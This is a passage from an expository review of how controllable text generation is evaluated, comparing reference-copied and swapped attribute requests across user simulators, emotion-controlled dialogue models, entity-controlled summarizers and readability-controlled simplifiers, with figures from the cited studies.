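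Policy-conditioned training keeps the whole-conversation label and adds a description of the agent, such as its system prompt (its developers' standing instructions). The simulator can then learn what a label implies with each kind of agent, and evaluators can still request outcomes. But evaluators need access to the prompt or a summary of the agent's behaviour, and the simulator has to generalise to agents not in its training data. Look-ahead bias remains because the label still describes how the conversation turned out.

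Reranking whole conversations from a simulator trained without labels is sound in principle, because the new agent takes part in every candidate, but it is very inefficient. Choosing the best of 512 conversations gave a similarity of 0.28 to the requested label, while a simulator trained on labels reached 0.69.

### Comparisons with real users

The researchers first tested simulators on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 models with no label, with a "scenario" label summarising the whole conversation, or with step-wise states. The scenario labels revealed a lot about the conversation, since the annotator had to describe how the request had evolved and even what role the agent had adopted.

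| | People | No label | Scenario label | Step-wise state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Gradual refinement of the request | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute both the long conversations and the detailed requests to look-ahead bias. They argue that the simulator continues until everything in the label has happened. In one of their shopping examples, a person asks for fashionable winter boots and mentions a preferred height only after seeing a pair that is too tall. The simulator with a whole-conversation label gives the colour, price limit, height and other requirements in its first message.

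The table supports their explanation better for length than for content. The simulator without a label also refined its requests much less often than people did, so labels cannot account for most of that shortfall. Step-wise states brought the number of turns close to the human figure, but detailed requests were still nearly twice as common as among people. The share of unresolved tasks was also further from the human level with step-wise states than with the scenario label.

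To see what happens when the assistant changes, the researchers extended the shopping dataset from *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) with conversations with ten new assistants, each with its own style. They trained simulators on nine footwear assistants and tested them with four others. One of the four, the "Efficient Matchmaker", had instructions to avoid pleasantries and stay under 40 words. People wrote 11.7 words per turn to it, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4. With the technical assistant, the standard simulator wrote too little, 8.8 words per turn compared with 12.0 for people, so no single correction for length would fix both errors.

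The researchers also compared how much total words per user varied among simulated users and among people. In the table below, a variance ratio of 1 means that the two groups varied equally.

| Simulator | Words per turn with the Efficient Matchmaker | Variance ratio, two turns | Variance ratio, six or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label | 25.4 | 1.76 | 7.19 |
| Whole-conversation label and agent's prompt | 13.2 | 1.28 | 2.14 |
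| Step-wise state | 14.1 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Step-wise state and agent's prompt | 11.8 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

The ratio of 7.19 is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.18 to 16.27. It also pools all four assistants, so part of the excess variance comes from writing too much to one and too little to another. A more direct check used classifiers to estimate the weights in Theorem 2. For the standard simulator, the variance of their product rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five, and from 0.19 to 3.81 in a repetition with Qwen3 models, which is the kind of growth the theorem describes.

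### Adherence above the human level

Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model judge how well each simulated conversation fitted its label, and how well the real conversations fitted the labels taken from them. For cognitive profiles, the real conversations scored 0.72, while an off-the-shelf model given the profile in its prompt scored 0.90. A higher control score is better in most tests of controllable generation, but these simulated users are meant to resemble the real ones. The researchers therefore read the excess as over-compliance, in which the model acts out its profile more consistently than a person would. The prompted model's scores also varied less from one conversation to the next. GPT-5.6, a judge from another developer, gave the real conversations 0.58 and the prompted model's 0.86, so the gap does not depend on a Gemini judge favouring Gemini output.

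Errors in the labels may explain part of the gap. If the annotator misjudged a user, a simulator that follows the mistaken label will fit it better than the real conversation does. The pattern also depends on the kind of label. With scenario labels, the prompted model scored 0.85, while the real conversations scored 0.92. The model fine-tuned on cognitive profiles had the opposite problem, scoring only 0.56.

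Prompted simulators can be too compliant even when their instructions do not come from a finished conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same prewritten customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. Some of the detailed opening requests that Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute to look-ahead bias may therefore reflect a general tendency of language models. Prompted models can also refuse too often. When Chen and colleagues had general-purpose models play customers, the customer left contact details in 5.8 to 79.7 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 51.24 percent for real customers.

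## Asking a dialogue model for every emotion in the same context

Single replies to a fixed context are free of look-ahead bias, so they suit a swapped-attribute test. Zhang and colleagues ran one in 2023 to check the robustness of their own method. The result is dated, since their four main systems all used a Chinese version of BART with 116 million parameters, but few other researchers have put the same systems through both kinds of test.

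The researchers drew 100 contexts from the DuLemon test set and requested all eight emotion labels for each one: happiness, liking, sadness, disgust, anger, fear, surprise and none. They kept the gender style and question label of the human reply, so only the emotion changed. Each method therefore produced 800 replies, which they graded with the classifier that had labelled the data.

### Four ways of using the same labels

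Rerank starts from a BART model fine-tuned on the conversations without labels. It samples five replies and ranks them by the sum of three classifier probabilities, for gender style, emotion and question type, so a reply with the wrong emotion can rank first if it scores well on the other two. The five replies are also probably similar, because at each step the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up half of the total probability.

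CTRL, in this comparison, is BART fine-tuned with three control codes appended to each context, one each for gender style, emotion and question type.

Director and DASC both use weighted decoding. *DIRECTOR* (2022) points out that a separate classifier, as in FUDGE, has to evaluate every candidate token at every step. Director instead adds a layer to the language model to score the whole vocabulary at once. Zhang and colleagues extended it to several attributes with one such layer for each of their 13 labels. This added 211 million parameters, nearly twice the size of BART.

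Director's training provides little information about most words. If a happy reply begins "nice to meet you", the layer for happiness learns that "nice" is a suitable first word. For every other word, including both "glad" and "sad", training pushes the estimate towards 0.5. DASC (Dialogue Attribute Space Controller), the researchers' own method, is meant to fix this. It gives each token one vector, e(token), which all the attributes share, and converts the language model's internal state into another vector, h_a, for each attribute a. The score is their dot product:

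score(a | past, token) = h_a · e(token)

Tokens with similar vectors get similar scores, so an example containing "nice" can also raise the score of "glad". Sharing the vectors cuts the extra parameters to 64 million.

### Scores with copied and swapped emotions

The table gives emotion accuracy on the ordinary test, where the requested emotion came from the human reply, and on the swapped test. The middle columns apply the baseline correction. They show the share of requests each method would have to follow to reach its ordinary score, and the accuracy that share would imply on the swapped test.

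| Method | Accuracy, copied emotion | Implied share obeyed | Predicted accuracy, all eight emotions | Actual accuracy, all eight emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 46.31% | 0% | 12.5% | not tested |
| Rerank | 54.93% | 16% | 26.5% | 17.00% |
| CTRL | 77.49% | 58% | 63.3% | 43.38% |
| Director | 86.73% | 75% | 78.4% | 61.88% |
| DASC | 86.07% | 74% | 77.3% | 65.38% |

CTRL lost 34 points. If it had followed 58 percent of requests in both tests, it would have lost only 14, because fewer of its default replies would have matched the request by chance. The other 20 points mean that CTRL followed a smaller share of the swapped requests, about 35 percent. Fewer chance matches also account for 28 of the 38 points Rerank lost, 8 of Director's 25, and 9 of DASC's 21.

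The ordinary test also understated the differences between the methods. DASC beat CTRL by less than 9 points with copied emotions and by 22 points with swapped ones.

Human ratings support the corrected figures for the ordinary test. Two volunteers judged replies to 100 contexts, chosen to give a more even spread of emotions. They found the requested emotion in 55 percent of the uncontrolled model's replies, 82 percent of CTRL's and 88 percent of DASC's. Correcting for the uncontrolled model's 55 percent gives 60 percent for CTRL and 73 percent for DASC, within two points of the classifier's figures. For the swapped test, the paper reports human ratings of quality but not of emotion, so those accuracies come only from the classifier.

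The volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 4 on how sensible and how interesting they were. The researchers also measured diversity with Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences as a percentage of all two-word sequences in the output.

| Method | Sensible, copied | Sensible, swapped | Interesting, copied | Interesting, swapped | Distinct-2, copied | Distinct-2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
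| CTRL | 3.46 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 18.91 | 21.07 |
| Director | 3.26 | 2.27 | 2.25 | 1.62 | 21.40 | 34.73 |
| DASC | 3.28 | 2.82 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 21.94 | 26.71 |

Director had the highest diversity score on the swapped test and the worst ratings. Zhang and colleagues thought this score looked abnormal and found that Director often wrote long replies that were ungrammatical, illogical and repetitive. In one example, a speaker feels guilty about seldom seeing his family and is told that they will understand. Asked to express fear, Director replied that he was afraid "my wife and children and my children would be seen by my parents". DASC wrote "But I am afraid that my wife and children will worry about me".

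Distinct-2 counts a new pair of words equally whether or not it makes sense. When the requests vary within a context, a model that ignores them may produce the same reply eight times, which lowers the score. Part of any increase can therefore simply mean that the output changed with the request.

CTRL's replies were more sensible than DASC's in both tests. On the swapped test, some of that advantage may come from replies that did not express the requested emotion, since a model can more easily produce a reply that fits the context if it ignores a request for disgust. Testing this would require the share of replies that were both sensible and in the requested emotion, because separate averages for emotion and quality do not show how often the two occurred together.

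### Why the methods failed

For Rerank, Zhang and colleagues blame the candidates. BART had not learned from the labels, so it seldom produced a reply with the wanted emotion for the classifier to choose. The swapped score fits this explanation. A method that gave the same reply to all eight requests would succeed exactly 100 times in 800, and Rerank succeeded 136 times. (The paper describes greedy decoding for this test, which always takes the most probable token. That would have left Rerank with one candidate and exactly 100 successes, so it must still have been sampling.)

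The paper reports only that CTRL's control does not generalise. This is most likely because CTRL learned from matched pairs, in which the context already predicts much of the emotion. CTRL could learn a code for a simple attribute, since it matched the question label 100 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the uncontrolled model. But nobody tested whether weakening the link between context and emotion in DuLemon would have helped.

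They conjecture that Director's result may have come from its many parameters overfitting the training data. They did not run the swapped test on a smaller Director or a larger DASC, which would have separated the effect of parameter count from that of the design. On the ordinary test, doubling DASC's extra parameters to 128 million changed little. Average control accuracy over the three aspects rose from 93.97 to 94.42 percent, and similarity to the reference fell from 70.42 to 70.26.

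Both Director and DASC would probably have lost accuracy even without overfitting, because multiplying the odds of suitable words has less effect when those words start out improbable. This doesn't explain why Director's text became so much worse than DASC's.

Some of the decline may come from decoding and model selection rather than from the requests. The researchers sampled replies in the ordinary test but used greedy decoding in the swapped one. They also kept the version of each model whose replies were most similar to human replies on a validation set, which favours models that write what the human wrote.

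### What the 800 replies leave open

Of the 800 requests, 100 asked for the emotion already in the human reply. If the methods satisfied those 100 at their ordinary rates, their accuracy on the other 700 was about 12 percent for Rerank, 39 percent for CTRL, 58 percent for Director and 62 percent for DASC. The published averages therefore overstate accuracy on absent emotions by three to five points for CTRL, Director and DASC. The uncontrolled baseline's default replies would score about 8 percent on the same 700 requests, so Rerank had hardly any control over emotion in those cases.

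A more serious problem is that the swap changed two things at once. The requested emotions did not suit the context, and many more of them were rare. Anger, surprise and fear made up three-eighths of the swapped requests, though they were scarce even in the sample balanced for human raters.

Rarity alone could account for all of CTRL's unexplained loss. If CTRL had never produced anger, surprise or fear, whether requested or not, and had produced the other five labels in 58 percent of the cases where they were requested, regardless of how well they fitted the context, it would have scored 41.5 percent, slightly below its actual 43.4. Those assumptions are extreme, but a published overall average cannot rule them out. Accuracy for each emotion, split by whether the reference had it, would show whether the model had too few training examples of fear in general or could not express fear in a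 cheerful conversation. More examples of fear would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

Some of the 700 requests may also have had no sensible answer, in which case a perfect score would not be desirable.

The swapped test provides too little evidence to rank the two best methods, DASC and Director, on accuracy. DASC leads by 28 replies out of 800, based on one training run of each model and only 100 contexts. Director's poor ratings are stronger evidence against it.

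The swap covered one dataset and one kind of attribute. Zhang and colleagues also tested DASC on English conversations in which one person seeks emotional support from another, requesting strategies such as restating the problem. They took these strategies from the human replies and did not swap them. Human raters found the requested strategy in 27 percent of the uncontrolled model's replies, 52 percent of CTRL's and 70 percent of DASC's.

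### Earlier tests that requested every emotion

The idea of requesting every emotion for the same message predates 2023. In *Emotional Chatting Machine* (2017), Zhou, Huang and colleagues did this with a chatbot trained on posts and replies from Chinese social media. They argued that no single emotion is correct for a reply to a post. A friend might answer a sad story with sympathy, an irritable stranger with anger and an enemy with delight.

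Three people judged replies to 200 posts, with one reply generated for each of six labels (anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness and other). A classifier also checked whether replies to the test posts expressed the requested emotion. An ordinary model that could not see the request matched it 17.9 percent of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance. The Emotional Chatting Machine matched it 77.3 percent of the time, far more often than chance would explain.

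The human judges gave much lower scores. On average across the five named emotions, they found the requested emotion in 42.4 percent of the machine's replies and 15.2 percent of the ordinary model's. Even if they had accepted every reply to the "other" label, the machine's average would have been only 52 percent. The classifier was right about only 62.3 percent of human-written sentences, and it had also labelled the training data, so the machine could have learned its mistakes.

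Zhou and colleagues also noticed failures when the requested emotion rarely follows the emotion of the post. In one example, someone posted that the truth made them laugh until they cried. Asked to reply angrily, the chatbot wrote "What do you mean? I don't understand." They attribute such failures to a lack of training examples, classifier errors, or both. They don't report accuracy for rare pairings, so it is unclear how common these failures are. Overall, 27.2 percent of the Emotional Chatting Machine's replies were both fully appropriate and in the requested emotion, compared with 9.0 percent of the ordinary model's.

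Zhou and Wang (2017), in *MojiTalk*, ran a much larger version on Twitter conversations, using 64 emojis as the attributes. They first requested the emoji used in the human reply, and their best model's output matched it 42.1 percent of the time. They then generated a reply to each of 30,299 tweets for every emoji, nearly two million replies per model. They used these replies to compare models on individual emojis, charting how often the requested emoji was among the classifier's top five predictions. They gave no overall accuracy for this second experiment, so copied and swapped requests can't be compared directly. All their models also received the emoji as input, so there was no uncontrolled baseline.

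*CDL* (2020) also used both kinds of request, but with different graders. A classifier graded replies when the request matched the reference's emotion, while people graded replies to all six requests for each of 200 messages. The human scores are again averages over five emotions.

| Model | Copied emotion, classifier | All emotions, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 24.4% | 20.4% |
| Emotional Chatting Machine | 75.3% | 48.3% |
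| *CDL* | 82.3% | 58.2% |

The change of grader could explain the Emotional Chatting Machine's entire 27-point drop, without any effect from swapping the emotions. When a classifier and human judges both graded swapped requests for the same kind of model, their scores differed by 35 points.

How much a reference-attribute test inflates the score depends heavily on the dataset. The uncontrolled model scored 24.4 percent on this dataset. No emotion made up more than 18 percent of the training replies, so requests copied from the reference replies were hard to match by luck. On DuLemon, where the eight emotion labels are much less evenly distributed, the uncontrolled model matched 46.3 percent of requests.

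### Tests on later models

No published study appears to have tested a current model on copied emotions and then on all the others in the same contexts. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' test of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which OpenAI has long since replaced. ChatGPT's emotion accuracy was 56.88 percent with copied emotions and 30.00 percent with all eight. The accuracy of BoB, a dialogue model they controlled with descriptions such as "I feel" followed by an emotion, fell from 64.76 to 30.13 percent.

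The uncontrolled score of 46.31 percent is BART's, so it cannot be used to correct ChatGPT's ordinary score. On the swapped test, where the baseline is 12.5 percent, a score of 30 percent implies that ChatGPT followed about a fifth of the requests. That may reflect the prompt more than the model. The researchers used a single template, which asked for a reply "in the voice of" the gender and emotion, and they acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the results.

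Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, tested Director and DASC again, this time on DailyDialog and with models up to Llama2-7B. Their paper has a section called "Robustness Test", but it varies the strength of control and does not request absent emotions. Their method adjusts that strength at every token. In the weighted decoding formula, it raises both the language model's probability and the classifier's to a power that depends on the entropy E of each, meaning how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens:

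power = 1 + 1 / (1 + E)

A distribution concentrated on one token gets a power near 2, and a widely spread one gets a power closer to 1. The classifier's power also has a fixed multiplier, which the robustness test varies. With the small DialoGPT model, this raised Director's emotion accuracy from 79.94 to 82.82 percent and DASC's from 74.65 to 75.74 percent.

These requests came from the labels of the human replies, and Shin and colleagues give no emotion accuracy for the model without control, so the amount of control is unknown. If the uncontrolled model matched 30 percent of the emotions, Director's 79.94 percent would mean that it followed 71 percent of requests. If the uncontrolled model matched 70 percent, Director would have followed only 33 percent. The formula suggests that the gain from the new method could also shrink on swapped requests, though nobody has tested this. When the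 context strongly suggests certain words, the language model is confident and the formula gives it more weight, but an unusual request needs it to have less.

They conclude that prompting offers less control than weighted decoding, but their Llama2-7B results on emotion do not support this. A plain prompt reached 76.28 percent, compared with 75.43 for Director and 75.66 with their adjustment. Prompting did much worse, however, at controlling what the reply does, such as asking or informing.

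More recent models can express emotions that clash with the context. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote everyday scenarios with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and requested six emotions after every outcome. In one case the model had to reply angrily to news that a team's brainstorming had led to a successful product launch. The prompt simply told the model to always reply in the given emotion. On 480 outcomes set aside for testing, Llama-3.2-3B expressed the requested emotion 99 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92 percent.

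Those scores are far above ChatGPT's 30 percent, but the graders had different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' classifier had to choose one of eight labels without the request. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the newer study, was given the requested emotion and judged whether the style matched, so several emotions could count as correct for the same text. The newer study also didn't score replies generated without a request, and it had no human replies, so it couldn't run the ordinary test, in which the requested emotion is copied from the human reply.

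Wang and colleagues do not break down the prompting results by outcome, but they do for a method that adjusts the neurons and attention heads they had linked to each emotion. When the target was sadness, this method made Qwen2.5-7B express it after 96 percent of bad outcomes and 32 percent of good ones. For happiness, the rates were 60 percent after bad outcomes and 100 percent after good ones, and for disgust they were 100 percent throughout. Each emotion was equally common in every type of context, so a shortage of requests for one emotion cannot explain these differences, as it might in DuLemon.

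Some recent tests still request only the emotion that fits the context. For *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a language model help write 80 test scenarios for each of eight emotions. Each scenario had to support its emotion without naming it, and they steered the model being tested towards that emotion alone. On these supportive scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.5 out of 100 for emotional intensity before any steering and 84.2 at the strongest setting. Disgust had the lowest starting score, at 54.7.

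## Asking summarizers and simplifiers for what the reference lacks

Some of the emotions requested in the dialogue tests may not have fit any sensible reply. Summarization mostly avoids this problem, because a news article names many people and places, the human summary mentions only a few of them, and a reader can reasonably ask about any of the others. A simple search can also check whether a summary contains a name, without a classifier. In 2017, the year of the Emotional Chatting Machine, summarization researchers were already separating requests that match the reference from requests that may not.

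### Entities from the top of the article and from further down

In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) trained a summarizer on CNN/DailyMail, which contains about 300,000 news articles with summaries of a few sentences. They replaced each entity (such as a person or place) with a numbered placeholder and put the requested entity's placeholder before the article as a control code. For training, they chose entities that appeared in the human summary but that an uncontrolled summarizer had left out, so the code gave the model information it would not have predicted from the article.

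Fan and colleagues first took their requests from the reference summaries. Adding the entity code raised ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, only from 37.73 to 38.17. They explain that the summaries often contained most of the reference's entities already, which is why requesting attributes from the reference is a flawed test of control.

They then took 100 test articles and requested each entity from the first three sentences, one at a time, before doing the same for every entity in the whole article. News articles usually begin with the most important facts, so a human summary is less likely to mention an entity that first appears later.

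| Origin of the requested entity | Mentioned without control | Mentioned with control | Baseline-corrected control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 15% | 61% | 0.54 |
| Whole article | 8% | 34% | 0.28 |

In both cases, the code made the model at least four times as likely to mention the requested entity, but the model followed a much smaller share of the requests when entities were drawn from the whole article. Those entities include the ones from the first three sentences, so the rate for the rest must have been below 34 percent. However, an entity's position is only a proxy for its absence from the reference, since a human summary can skip a name in the first sentence or include one from the last.

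### Control that does not weaken

*CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) separately tested requests for "important" entities, which were in the reference, and "unimportant" ones, which were in neither the reference nor the article's first three sentences. It compared its summarizer, also called CTRLsum, with BART fine-tuned on the same articles without any requests. Two people who knew which entity had been requested scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the summary gave the main facts about the entity) and relevance (which penalised unrelated material).

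| | Accuracy, entity in the reference | Accuracy, entity absent | Relevance, entity in the reference | Relevance, entity absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled BART | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| CTRLsum | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

When the requested entity was in the reference, BART, which was not given the request, scored slightly higher for accuracy than CTRLsum, which was, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the entity was absent, BART's score collapsed and CTRLsum's did not fall. The ordinary test, which only requests entities found in the reference, is often criticised for making weak control look strong, but here it made CTRLsum's effective control look worthless.

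He and colleagues personally contacted the two raters, a physics researcher and a law graduate. They had first tried crowdworkers, who tended to ignore the request and gave very low scores to summaries about minor entities because those summaries left out the article's main news. Human judges can therefore favour the reference's content too, even when their instructions tell them not to.

Only two people rated the output, but automatic counts gave the same result. The researchers requested every entity in 100 articles, as Fan and colleagues had done. CTRLsum mentioned 97.6 percent of the entities from the first three sentences and 94.8 percent of those from the whole article, while uncontrolled BART mentioned 61.4 and 29.0 percent. Baseline-corrected control was therefore almost the same for both groups, at 0.94 and 0.93.

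Uncontrolled BART did about as well as Fan and colleagues' controlled model, which had scored 61 and 34 percent. A difference in counting may partly explain this, since He and colleagues copied the older figures instead of rerunning the model.

Focusing on a requested entity did not make CTRLsum's summaries less truthful. Crowdworkers judged 99 percent of its summaries about important entities and all of those about unimportant ones to be consistent with the article, compared with 98 percent for uncontrolled BART. One article in the paper reports that Americans on the no-fly list will now learn why they are on it. The reference summary does not mention Virginia, but when asked about it, CTRLsum wrote a single correct sentence about a legal challenge in the federal courts of Oregon and Virginia.

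### How the keyword training works

CTRLsum uses keywords to control summaries, rather than a fixed set of control codes. For each training example, a program selects the article sentences that overlap most with the human summary and finds the word sequences they share with it. It removes duplicates and common words such as "the", then puts the remaining keywords in front of the article. The model learns to write the human summary from the keywords and the article. After training, a user can enter a name as the keyword or let a separate model predict keywords from the article.

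All the training keywords come from the reference, so CTRLsum learned entirely from matched pairs, as the emotion models did. It probably learned to follow the keywords anyway because, unlike an emotion label, they include most of the summary's content words. He and colleagues kept most of those words so that the model would not ignore what users typed. The model came to depend on the keywords so heavily that it rarely introduced new words, and they had to delete some keywords at random during training to weaken this dependence.

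The keywords alone were not enough. When the researchers trained the same kind of convolutional network that Fan and colleagues used, it mentioned only 50.1 percent of the entities from the first three sentences and 23.3 percent of those from the whole article, which was worse than the 2017 system. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reached 92.6 and 88.3 percent without any pretraining. Most of the improvement since 2017 therefore came from the architecture.

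Asking in words did not work. When the researchers made the model begin its output with "a summary focused on" and the entity's name, it mentioned the entity 17.6 percent of the time, less often than BART did with no request. BART was not trained to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence about later models.

### Similarity and obedience come apart

He and colleagues also fine-tuned BART with length codes like those of Fan and colleagues, using five length ranges. To measure similarity to the reference, they requested the reference's own length. To measure how well the model's summaries matched the requested length, they requested all five lengths for each of 1,000 articles. The table compares this model with CTRLsum on news articles. ROUGE-2 measures overlap in two-word sequences.

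| Information taken from the reference | ROUGE-2 without it | ROUGE-2 with it | Obedience when requests vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length code, BART | 21.25 | 21.10 | correlation of −0.02 between requested and actual length |
| Length, CTRLsum | 22.35 | 22.60 | correlation of 0.53 |
| Entities, CTRLsum | 22.35 | 25.98 | 94.8% of requested entities mentioned |

The length code had no effect on BART's summaries, and this was hardly visible in the similarity scores. BERTScore, the other similarity measure, even rose slightly, from 0.336 to 0.346. Such codes had worked on Fan et al.'s weaker summarizer. He et al. suggest that a stronger summarizer learns to predict a suitable length from the article, so the code adds little. A control technique can therefore stop working when the underlying model improves.

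CTRLsum controls summary length indirectly, through the number of keywords. Its output length followed the requested length, though far from perfectly, and giving it the reference's length barely brought its summaries closer to the reference.

Entities had a much larger effect on similarity because they reveal what the reference is about. When the researchers supplied all the reference's keywords, ROUGE-2 reached 40.42. Yet crowdworkers rated these summaries almost the same as those written from predicted keywords. The two sets each scored 4.6 out of 5 for factual consistency and 4.1 for both fluency and coherence, while relevance rose from 4.6 to 4.7. The researchers warn that non-experts may be unreliable judges of summaries, but because the ratings barely changed, the 18-point gain in ROUGE-2 probably came from leaked content rather than better writing.

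### Several entities at once

In *PromptSum*, Ravaut, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the task harder by requesting several entities at once and counting a summary as a success only if it mentioned all of them. For each of four datasets, they adapted a pretrained summarizer with only 100 training examples and tested it on 100 documents. One test requested all the entities in the reference, and others requested entities drawn at random from the source.

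| Dataset | Entities in an average reference | All reference entities | Two random entities | Five random entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 5.7 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 41.3% |
| XSum (news in one sentence) | 2.9 | 89.3% | 56.4% | 17.2% |
| SAMSum (everyday chats) | 3.3 | 86.6% | 64.3% | 41.9% |
| BillSum (US bills) | 14.0 | 9.0% | 35.5% | 20.0% |

On XSum, the summarizer fitted in about three reference entities far more often than two random ones. On BillSum, it succeeded 9 percent of the time with reference entities and 20 percent with random ones, but a success required including about 14 reference entities compared with five random ones. If the summarizer includes each entity independently, those rates imply about an 84 percent chance of including each reference entity and 72 percent for each random one. By the same rough calculation, reference entities were easier to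 include on all four datasets. The size of the advantage is uncertain because documents differ in how many entities they have, and some entities tend to appear together.

Without an uncontrolled baseline, we can't tell how much of that advantage was coincidence. Some of the random requests were also unreasonable, since the average XSum summary has only 23 words and five unrelated names may not fit into one sensible sentence.

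Ravaut and colleagues also retrained CTRLsum on 100 examples. When asked to mention a single random entity, the retrained model did so in 52 percent of CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 94.8 percent in the original CTRLsum paper. The two tests differ in other ways, but the drop suggests that CTRLsum's robustness depends on plentiful training data.

If a requested entity is also missing from the source, including it makes the summary less accurate. PromptSum normally predicts its own list of entities before writing, and the list sometimes includes names that are not in the document. In those cases, 11.2 percent of the entities in its CNN/DailyMail summaries were invented. The figure fell to 2.7 percent after the researchers deleted those names from the lists. A fair test of entity control should therefore request names that are in the source but not in the reference.

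### Simplifiers without the reference's settings

Text simplification rewrites a passage for readers such as children or language learners. Its control attributes are usually amounts, such as how much shorter the new sentence should be. *Controllable Sentence Simplification* (Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACCESS, a system that computes its control codes by comparing each training sentence with its human simplification. In one example, a 71-character sentence about a man who settled in London and devoted himself to teaching becomes "He teaches in London," which has 22 characters, so the length code is 0.3. Three other codes compare the two sentences' spelling, word rarity and depth of grammatical structure.

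A user has no human simplification from which to compute these codes. Martin and colleagues therefore used one setting for every test sentence, choosing the values with the best SARI score on a separate validation set. SARI compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with the changes people made. The chosen length ratio was 0.95, close to the average of 0.93 in the human simplifications. This procedure adjusts the system to the typical reference without giving it information about any individual one.

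To test whether the outputs matched the settings, they also varied the settings for the same sentences. Output lengths clustered around each requested ratio, from 0.25 to 1, with little overlap. The other three settings, when used alone, mainly shortened the sentence, because a shorter sentence tends to have simpler grammar and fewer rare words. To see what else each setting did, they had to request an unchanged length as well.

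Some settings damaged the text. Asking for a sentence very unlike the original produced ungrammatical output, and asking for more common words turned a description of the heavy metal album *Iron Maiden* into a statement that Iron Maiden is a city in Arkansas.

*MUSS* (2020) used the same four codes to give the model "oracle information on the target sequence" during training. The training pairs were paraphrases from the web instead of simplifications, so the targets weren't chosen to be simpler than the originals. With the codes set to values that suited simplification, the system still scored 42.65 on one English benchmark, compared with 40.13 for ACCESS. This suggests that a model can learn the codes from one kind of rewriting and use them for another, although MUSS also started from a stronger pretrained model.

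The harm from losing the reference's settings was much clearer when each sentence needed a particular reading level. *Controlling Pre-trained Language Models for Grade-Specific Text Simplification* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) used news articles that exist in several versions for different US school grades. An output counted as correct if a readability formula, based on word and sentence length, placed it within one grade of the human version.

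| Source of the settings | Correct grade | Outputs identical to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human version of the same sentence | 56.7% | 12% |
| One setting for every sentence | 3.1% | 0% |
| Average for the source and target grades | 32.7% | 0% |
| Prediction for each sentence | 36.3% | 3% |
| No detailed settings, only the grades | 39.8% | 34% |

The first row is the reference-attribute test, which uses the reference's settings. A teacher who wants a fifth-grade version of a new article can't use those, and the best realistic alternative was 17 points worse. SARI also fell, from 53.53 with the reference's settings to 45.65 with predicted ones. A single setting did very badly because it was the same for every sentence and requested grade, and because the researchers had chosen it for its SARI score, as earlier work did.

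The last row looks better than it is. A model given only the source and target grades left about a third of the sentences unchanged, whereas the human editors left 12 percent unchanged. On the sentences the editors changed, its accuracy was 34.2 percent, almost the same as the 34.0 percent from predicted settings.

The scoring may also be too strict. It compares each output with the measured grade of one human sentence instead of the grade the user requested, so a suitable fifth-grade sentence counts as wrong if the human version was much simpler.

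### Reading level in newer models

Most of these systems had to be trained to use their control codes, but developers now usually put the request in a prompt. In *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), for instance, one sentence specifies an exact number of words, a topic, a speaker and how much detail to give about named entities.

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest recent test of reading level, a competition in which systems had to rewrite English passages from level B2 or C1 at both A2 and B1. These levels belong to the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), whose six levels run from A1 for beginners to C2. English teachers had written a reference for each target level, so the organisers could compare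 each output with a reference at the requested level.

A classifier estimated the level of every output, and the organisers calculated the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight than small ones. The errors of the 48 submissions ranged from 0.000 to 1.600 levels. A system that always wrote at B1, regardless of the level requested, would be right half the time and one level off otherwise, for an error of 0.71. Seventeen submissions did no better than that. They may well have made the texts simpler, but their scores are no evidence that they could distinguish the two requests.

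Three submissions had no measured error. The winning team prompted six models, including GPT-5, in four ways to generate up to 120 candidates for each passage. It then selected among them by estimated level and how well they preserved the meaning. This is reranking, but unlike in the DuLemon test, the team chose among many candidates from models that had seen the request.

The other two perfect submissions came from a team that used the organisers' own classifier to select its outputs, which partly explains their zero error. The same classifier placed the teachers' rewrites an average of 0.6 levels from their intended targets. A score of zero therefore means perfect agreement with the classifier, but not necessarily a more suitable text than a teacher would write. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that current systems are beginning to reach the limits of the automatic measures.

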